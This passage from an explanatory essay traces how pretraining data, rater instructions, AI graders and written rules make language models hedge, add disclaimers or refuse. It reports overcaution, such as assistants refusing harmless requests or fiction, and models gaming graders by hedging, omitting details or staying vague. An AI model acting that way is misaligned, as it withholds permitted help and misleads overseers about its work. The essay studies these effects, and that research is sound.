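In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why filtering has so little effect. In an invented world of drugs and side effects, models trained only on harmless text could still combine facts into harmful answers. Removing the worst documents leaves most of the relevant knowledge in place and doesn't train a model to refuse. Refusals in the pretraining text could also make a model refuse harmless requests. Maini and colleagues mention a modest effect of this kind, but their method didn't seem to increase refusals when they tested 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

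Maini and colleagues had Llama 3.1 turn unsafe web pages into educational material, with instructions to include explicit disclaimers or context before any sensitive idea. The resulting corpus contains about 100 billion tokens. A base model trained on it would learn to add warnings before any tuning on raters' feedback. A researcher who compared this model with its tuned version would correctly conclude that the warnings came from pretraining, but they would be in the pretraining data only because developers had asked another tuned model to write them.

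### When chatbot text gets in by accident

Most chatbot text enters a corpus without anyone planning it, and so far it seems to affect base models less than one might fear. Šekrst expected OLMo 2 to pick up chatbot boilerplate from the web, since its corpus, unlike Pythia's, included chatbot transcripts. She measured how likely the base model was to continue "As an AI language model, I don't have" with "feelings". After four trillion tokens, the probability was only 0.1 per cent. The model gave "access", a word that people often write after "I don't have", a probability of 96 per cent. After supervised fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens, the probability of "feelings" was 25 per cent.

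The phrase counts help explain this. Dolma's rate for "as an AI language model" amounts to about 730 uses in 2.6 trillion tokens. The example conversations contain about 1,700 in a collection some 4,000 times smaller. (Dolma is an approximation here, because the Allen Institute trained OLMo 2 on a somewhat different mixture.)

The base model still seems to have learned how chatbots talk from chatbot text or writing about chatbots. It spoke as an AI 765 times across all its checkpoints, far more often than the small Pythia did. But 74 per cent of these cases came from prompts that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. When it got a plain question, it spoke as an AI less than 1 per cent of the time. Post-training made speaking as an AI the default way of answering questions.

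The model had one billion parameters, and its corpus contained little chatbot text compared with today's web. A larger model trained on a 2026 crawl might behave differently.

### How much of the web machines now write

The best current estimate, from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), is that about 24 per cent of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The estimate is based on a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for pretraining. The share was near zero before 2022, grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

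Programs that detect machine-written text make mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages they flag isn't the share that machines wrote. In its simplest form, the correction is

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 25 per cent of all pages, and is known to flag 5 per cent of human pages and 90 per cent of machine-written ones. The true share of machine-written pages is then (25 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or about 23.5 per cent. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation, with two detectors and separate error rates for different kinds of page. They estimated the rate of false alarms partly from crawls made before 2022, since nearly every page flagged there must be human.

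Their figure counts pages, so it doesn't show what share of the words came from a machine. A page with one edited paragraph counts as much as one that a chatbot wrote entirely. The figure was 27.5 per cent on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and clubs, and 11.6 per cent on the most connected, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. A developer who favours well-known sources will therefore collect less machine-written text than one who takes everything.

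Other measurements suggest slower growth. Visokay and colleagues cite a finding by the company Graphite that the machine-written share of *new* English articles stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. The machine-written share of all pages can still rise, because new pages replace or outnumber older human-written ones. It is harder to see why that rise would speed up, unless machine-written text is spreading mainly in other kinds of pages.

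### What people publish from a chatbot

Some kinds of chatbot caution reach the web more easily than others. Someone who asks for an essay and gets a refusal has no essay to publish, though they may post a complaint about the refusal. A disclaimer such as "consult a professional" is easy to delete. Hedges and a noncommittal tone are spread throughout the text, so they are likely to remain unless the user rewrites it.

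In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (March 2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues studied how writing with a model affects people's opinions. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini to use as they liked. The other 45 wrote alone. Of the 55, 28 used the model lightly or not at all, and the rest had it generate much of the text. These heavy users were 68.9 per cent more likely than people who wrote alone to produce an essay that took neither side.

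That increase is relative. If, for example, 30 per cent of the essays written alone were neutral, about 51 per cent of heavy users' essays would be neutral.

The researchers assigned access at random, but the participants decided how heavily to use it. People with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let a model write for them, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. If the heavy users were just people who were already undecided, the two groups would have about the same share of neutral essays. Another model, GPT-4o, judged which essays were neutral, and its judgments may differ from a human reader's.

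An essay can also be neutral without hedging, as in "Money buys comfort. It does not buy friendship." Essays written with heavy use of the model had about half as many pronouns as those written without it, so they probably had fewer uses of "I think", the most common hedge in Stack Exchange answers. Machine-assisted text could therefore make the web both less opinionated and less hedged.

Models sometimes make people's writing less neutral. When Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, the revisions tended to favour the cars. In one case, a model turned a balanced summary into a firm argument that the benefits outweighed the risks.

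Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as people who wrote alone, so they would presumably be willing to post the essays. People even submit machine-written text where the rules forbid it. The researchers cite an analysis of the 75,000 peer reviews for a major machine learning conference in 2026, which found that models had written 21 per cent of them even though the organisers had banned it.

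### The feedback loop

A company trains a model to write in a certain way, people publish what it writes, and another company trains a new base model on that text. Visokay and colleagues point out that older models increasingly shape the style of newer ones. But they measured how much machine-written text there is, not its effect on any model.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect on hedging could be. Suppose people use 12 hedges per 1,000 words, a base model hedges exactly as often as its corpus, and post-training always adds 6. The first chatbot, whose base model learned only from people, uses 18. If chatbot prose then makes up 24 per cent of the next corpus, that corpus averages 0.76 × 12 + 0.24 × 18 ≈ 13.4, and the next chatbot uses 19.4. If every generation repeats this with the same share of chatbot text, the rate approaches

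human rate + (change in post-training) ÷ (1 − chatbot share of the corpus)

The limit here is 12 + 6 ÷ 0.76, or about 19.9. The loop makes the chatbots hedge more, but the rate levels off because people still write most of the corpus. If chatbots wrote half of it, the limit would be 24.

By then the base model in the first case uses about 13.9 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 12 for people. A researcher who compared it with its tuned version would count all 13.9 as inherited. In a sense they are, but 1.9 of them come from the post-training of older models rather than from human writers.

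The loop can also remove hedges. If post-training removes 6 hedges instead of adding 6, the limit is 12 − 6 ÷ 0.76, or about 4.1, and each new base model hedges less than people do. The evidence from factual answers makes a decrease in hedging at least as likely as an increase.

The calculation assumes that post-training shifts a model's hedging rate by a fixed amount. Raters and written rules may instead push every model towards the same rate, wherever it starts. Chatbots would then stay at 18 from one generation to the next, and only the base models would change. Researchers could test which explanation is right by giving the same post-training to two base models, one trained on text from before ChatGPT and the other on a recent crawl, and then counting the hedges in each model's output.

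## Graders and written rules that add or remove caution

OpenAI may have taught InstructGPT to hedge too much by telling graders to reward humility. InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 that the company had tuned with RLHF to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives an example. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. It listed unknown factors, such as the density of the cannonball, then offered outcomes ranging from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. The researchers thought the pumpkin would most likely explode.

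The researchers suspected that their own instructions were partly to blame for the hedging. They had told their labelers, the people they paid to compare answers, to reward epistemic humility, which means admitting the limits of what one knows. The labelers may therefore have preferred answers with hedges, and the reward model would then have learned the same preference. The researchers had noticed the habit while using the model, and they picked the pumpkin question to illustrate it.

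GPT-3 itself replied that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in. This absurd answer has no hedges, which fits the idea that tuning added them, though one answer from each model proves little. InstructGPT's hedges also didn't track the truth, since it was about as tentative over a ridiculous question as over an easy one. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it said there was no clear answer and set out several theories.

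OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for these ratings, and usually only one of them judged each pair of answers. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room, and they acknowledge that the model reflects their own preferences as well as the contractors'. A line in the instructions can therefore change how a model responds to all its users.

### Evasive answers at Anthropic

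Anthropic's early assistants had a similar problem with disclaimers and refusals. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), many gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed displeasure.

The researchers traced this to how they had collected ratings. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful, and at each step they chose the *more* harmful of two replies. These choices taught the reward model what to avoid but gave it no examples of good replies to harmful requests. A model could score very well by recognising such requests and replying "I can't answer that", which is easier to learn than being helpful. The researchers would have preferred a model that acted as what they called a "hostage negotiator",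 explaining why the request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it.

The researchers also trained reward models on different mixtures of ratings. Those trained only on harmlessness ratings picked the more helpful answer significantly less often than chance. They partly solved the problem by using a larger share of ordinary requests for help during RLHF.

Later that year Anthropic set out to build an assistant that was never evasive. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report in *Constitutional AI* that after one objectionable request, the earlier assistant could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. They replaced the crowdworkers' harmlessness ratings with ratings from a language model guided by a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution. They first had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then fine-tuned it on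 the rewrites. An AI grader then compared pairs of answers using the principles. They trained a new reward model on the grader's 182,831 judgements and on human ratings of helpfulness.

Bai and colleagues say the resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive". It still declined harmful requests, and the main change was that it gave reasons. In one example, a user asks for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant replies that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.

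They also changed the instructions for crowdworkers, who now had to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Under the new instructions, the older kind of assistant scored worse on harmlessness late in its training. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming more evasive, because its reward model was trained on the old ratings and still rewarded evasion. If so, the new raters were marking it down for behavior that the earlier ratings had taught it. The new instructions probably explain most of this change in ratings, though Anthropic had also started hiring its raters through a different company.

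After too much training with the AI grader, the assistant began telling people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. When someone asked whether white people were superior, it firmly said no and then assured the user that they were worthy exactly as they were. This reassurance was a new kind of boilerplate, as automatic as "I can't answer that", although no list of hedges would include it. Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

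Bai and colleagues also capped the grader's preference for one reply over another at 60 per cent. When the grader reasoned in writing before choosing, its preference was usually close to 0 or 100 per cent, and models trained on those judgements gave more extreme replies. In the standard reward model, a preference of 99 per cent implies a difference in score of about 4.6, while 60 per cent implies only 0.4. The model therefore gains much less reward for repeating whatever the grader prefers.

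The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that RLHF itself isn't to blame for excessive refusals. It gives the example of an assistant that wouldn't explain how to kill Python processes on a server, on the grounds that it shouldn't recommend "harming processes or systems". Developers usually fix such faults by changing the training data. Anthropic's experience supports this, since reinforcement learning produced an evasive assistant with one set of ratings and a talkative one with another.

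### When a hedge pays

None of these companies set out to reward empty caution, but a grader that punishes mistakes can do so anyway. Suppose a grader gives these scores:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 1 | −1 |
| Hedged | 0.7 | −0.2 |

A hedge costs the model 0.3 when the answer is right and saves it 0.8 when the answer is wrong. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, hedging pays when

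0.8 × (1 − p) > 0.3 × p

which is true for any p below about 0.73. A model trained on these scores should hedge whenever it is less than 73 per cent sure. This is useful behaviour, because the hedges tell users which answers to doubt. But if the grader gives a hedged right answer the full score of 1, hedging costs nothing, and the model should hedge everything it isn't certain of.

The calculation assumes that the grader always recognises a wrong answer. Suppose it recognises only a fraction d of them and scores the rest as if they were right. Hedging then pays when

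p < 1 − 0.27 ÷ d

The threshold is 73 per cent, as before, if the grader catches every error, and about 45 per cent if it catches half. If it catches only a quarter, hedging is never worthwhile, because most wrong answers are marked right and a hedge only lowers their score. The same scores can therefore train a cautious model or a bold one, depending on how many errors the grader catches.

### Captions written for a judge

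*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) presents a method for training models to describe images, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the grader. The grader compares the model's caption with a reference caption, lists the differences, checks each one against the image, and rates how serious any errors are. A model could avoid errors by hedging, for example by writing "a red or possibly orange awning". The researchers expected this and added two defences.

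They told the grader to treat a hedge as an error when the image clearly settles the matter, and to accept it when the image is truly ambiguous. They also had a program count hedging phrases and reduce the reward for using too many:

new reward = reward × e raised to −0.1 × (hedges beyond the quota)

The quota is one hedge for every 90 words, rounded down. Each hedge over the quota multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so two extra hedges reduce it to 0.819 of its original value and five reduce it to 0.607. A 200-word caption can have two hedges without penalty. With seven, a reward of 0.80 drops to 0.49.

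Rewards can't exceed 1, so a caption that already earns more than 0.607 can't gain from five extra hedges, no matter how many errors they hide. Training compares eight captions of the same image, so even a small reduction in reward can rank a heavily hedged caption below the others.

The program's word list includes "around", so it may penalise "people gathered around a table". It also has no access to the image. Someone describing a photograph taken in thick fog might have good reason to write "possibly" six times, but the program would reduce the reward even if the grader accepted every use.

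The trained model used 8.9 hedging phrases per 1,000 words with the penalty and 17.5 without it. The quota allows at most 11 per 1,000, and usually somewhat less because of rounding, so on average the model hedged about as often as it could without being penalized. Its hedge rate seems to have depended more on the quota the researchers chose than on how doubtful the images were. Because the comparison is between two trained models, it shows how many hedges the penalty removed but not how many the grader had encouraged.

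Most of the hedges that the penalty removed don't seem to have been preventing real mistakes. On 160 test images, the model trained with the penalty made 1.52 false claims per image, against 1.60 without it. It may have dropped a few doubtful details instead of asserting them, since missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80 per image. But on a larger set of 3,000 images, it made slightly more errors than the model trained without the penalty, as judged against the reference captions.

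The researchers also tried two simpler graders, which gave each caption a single mark out of ten. The captions soon became much shorter, with fewer false claims but more of the picture left out. Both graders had instructions to penalise strategic hedging, and to penalise a false detail more than a missing one, so it was safest to omit a doubtful detail. Facebook users did something similar when they abandoned a draft instead of softening it. Counting hedges would not detect either behaviour.

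### A taste for vague answers

Vagueness is another way to avoid being caught in a mistake. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) defines a vague answer as one that makes many broad claims and few specific ones. One of its specific answers is that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague version is that exercise supports health and enhances well-being.

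In one study, GPT-4o wrote vaguer and more specific versions of answers to 100 questions, mostly about research on language technology. People and four reward models then chose between the versions. The reward models favoured vague answers much more than people did, and disagreed with the majority of human judges on more than half the pairs, which is worse than chance. Three commercial models used as judges also favoured vagueness more than people did.

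Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove false, so the people who rated the training data may have penalised them less. They didn't test this explanation, but they did reduce the problem by training the reward models further on pairs in which the vague answer lost. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points, and their scores on a general test barely changed.

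Reward models don't always rank vague replies highly. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied replies to requests that could be harmless or harmful, such as one for classic jokes that somebody might use to offend people. One kind of reply was deliberately vague. It seemed cooperative but gave only general information, without stating that anything was withheld. The 480 participants liked this kind better than any other way of declining, and it caused less than half as much ill feeling as a flat refusal. Yet reward models often ranked it last. When the request came with a malicious motive, several of them ranked a flat refusal first.

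Both studies included reward models trained on the same preference dataset, so the difference probably lies in the questions. A broad answer to a research question may look thorough, but the same reward models may have learned that a good answer to a sensitive question either helps or clearly declines.

### Politeness and hedges

Training a reward model to prefer polite answers may also increase its preference for hedges. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, found a sign of this while studying whether reward models trained to prefer harmful advice in one field would prefer it in others. For comparison, they trained one reward model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, always marking the politer answer as better.

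They then measured whether the model scored the more hedged answer higher in other pairs. The correlation between the difference in score and the difference in hedges rose noticeably, from 0.07 before this training to 0.26 afterwards, but was still weak.

The politer answers had about 6.1 hedges each, 37 per cent more than the 4.4 in the others, so the model had some opportunity to learn to favour hedges. But the politer answers were also 29 per cent longer, and per 1,000 tokens they had about 44 hedges, compared with 41 in the others. The model may therefore have learned to favour long answers. In the one pair that Puri and Prakash print, the politer answer has fewer hedges. It thanks the user and recommends water and rest, while the other says that headaches "can, in many cases" be related to caffeine withdrawal or eye strain.

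The politer answers also tended to be less specific. In that pair, the polite version doesn't mention caffeine or eye strain. A developer who rewards warmth could therefore get vaguer answers, even if the number of hedges stays the same.

The training may also reduce quality. Before it, the reward model scored sound advice above harmful advice in all 799 test pairs. Afterwards, it scored the harmful advice higher in 9.5 per cent of them. Puri and Prakash suggest that hedging is one reason, because the harmful answers in that test had more hedges on average. They also note that the harmful answers were more reassuring, as the polite ones had been.

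### Why other graders punish hedges

These results seem to conflict with the tests on factual questions, in which reward models gave lower scores to answers that began with "I'm not entirely sure". One likely reason is that the graders differ in how well they can check an answer. The caption grader has access to the image, so a false claim is likely to lower the model's score and a hedge can help. A reward model scoring a factual answer often has to rely on what it learned in training. When that isn't enough to judge whether the answer is right, it can still detect that the writer sounds unsure.

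This can't be the whole explanation, because some of those reward models penalised hedges even on questions where they could identify the right answer. The kind of caution also matters. A reward model could penalise an open admission of doubt, such as "I'm not entirely sure", but reward a vague claim that is hard to refute, such as "exercise supports health". A language model trained on those rewards could learn to sound confident while making few definite claims.

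Raters' instructions differ too. OpenAI told its labelers to value humility, and raters without that instruction might well prefer a direct answer. InstructGPT's hedging and the later penalties on hedges are compatible because they come from different people doing different jobs.

If the ability to find mistakes matters most, better graders should increase the incentive to hedge. Developers who improve their fact-checking would then have to decide how much to penalize hedging, as the caption researchers did, or their models could start hedging because it protects their scores.

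### What the written rules say

Companies also write rules about how much caution they want from their models. These rules can affect training directly when an AI grader applies a one-sentence principle about caveats in thousands of comparisons between answers. Bai and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that their method could train a model to attach heavy caveats to certain kinds of advice.

Anthropic has since written rules against needless caution. Its January 2026 constitution treats unnecessary caveats, unrequested moralising, refusals based on unlikely harms, and refusals to engage with fiction as faults. Anthropic also wants Claude to express calibrated confidence, so the rules don't discourage hedging when Claude is unsure.

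Under the same document, Claude should be open about declining and should not present a weakened answer as a full one. This rules out the deliberately vague replies that people liked best in Zheng and colleagues' study. Anthropic has a good argument for its rule, since users who don't know that something is missing can't look for it elsewhere. But ratings from ordinary users could lead a model to give vague replies.

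OpenAI's first Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranked answers to factual questions in May 2024. From best to worst, the order was: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The scores in the earlier table follow this order if giving no answer scores zero. With those scores, a model should answer plainly when it is more than 73 per cent sure, hedge when it is between 22 and 73 per cent sure, and otherwise say that it doesn't know.

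The ranking alone doesn't determine how often a model should hedge. If a hedged right answer scores 0.95 instead of 0.7, the ranking is the same, but the model should hedge unless it is at least 94 per cent sure. If a hedged right answer scores 0.3, the model should answer plainly whenever it is more than 53 per cent sure. Two companies could adopt the same rule and train models that sound very different, and a reader couldn't predict from the rule which model would hedge more.

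### Complaints about current models

Some users think models have become more cautious despite such rules. In *I used to love Claude*, a column for the technology site Android Authority, Grush (2026) describes asking Claude Sonnet 5 for help with a story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on religious claims. Claude refused, even after Grush explained that it was fiction. When he repeated the prompts in a new conversation, the same model went along with the story.

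The inconsistency makes single examples hard to interpret. Models generate text partly at random, so if a model refuses a request 10 per cent of the time, some users will see it refuse and others will see it comply. To find out whether refusals had become more common, someone would have to send each version of Claude the same requests many times.

Grush suspects, mainly because of the timing, that Anthropic tightened its safeguards after the US government called another of its models, Fable 5, a security risk. He had the most trouble with Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6, and the least with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so the difference isn't simply between old and new models.

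Of the 168 readers who voted in the column's poll, 36 per cent said Claude had become far too preachy, 14 per cent had run into a problem once or twice, and 39 per cent had not noticed one. People who open an article about Claude getting worse are probably more likely than other users to agree with it.

Horn (November 2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, complains that the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic often add a caveat or a small disagreement, even when the right answer is just "yes" or "no". In his example, Claude Opus 5.5 called a claim literally wrong but added that "a weaker version of it is plausible". He finds such language constant and largely unrelated to whether the claim is true. His short post is one user's observation and doesn't include a count.

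Horn offers three guesses about the cause. The models may be trying to avoid *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear), they may be performing nuance because clever people do, or reinforcement learning may have rewarded caveats and attempts to "sharpen" a claim. These explanations can overlap, since developers who wanted less flattery might have rewarded small disagreements, and the model could have learned how to word them from articles and forum posts by people who wanted to sound clever.

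Parikh's finding that many recent models agree less often when a user adds "right?" fits the first guess, since a model trained not to flatter might learn to agree less often with users who expect agreement. A more direct test would present the same claims either as the user's opinion or as sentences from a textbook. If the models are avoiding flattery, they should qualify a claim more often when it is presented as the user's opinion.

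To test the other two guesses, a company could have its base model and later checkpoints continue human experts' answers to the same questions, and see at which stage needless qualifications become common. Both tests should include some claims that are true without qualification and some that need a caveat, so that habitual hedging can be distinguished from warranted caution.
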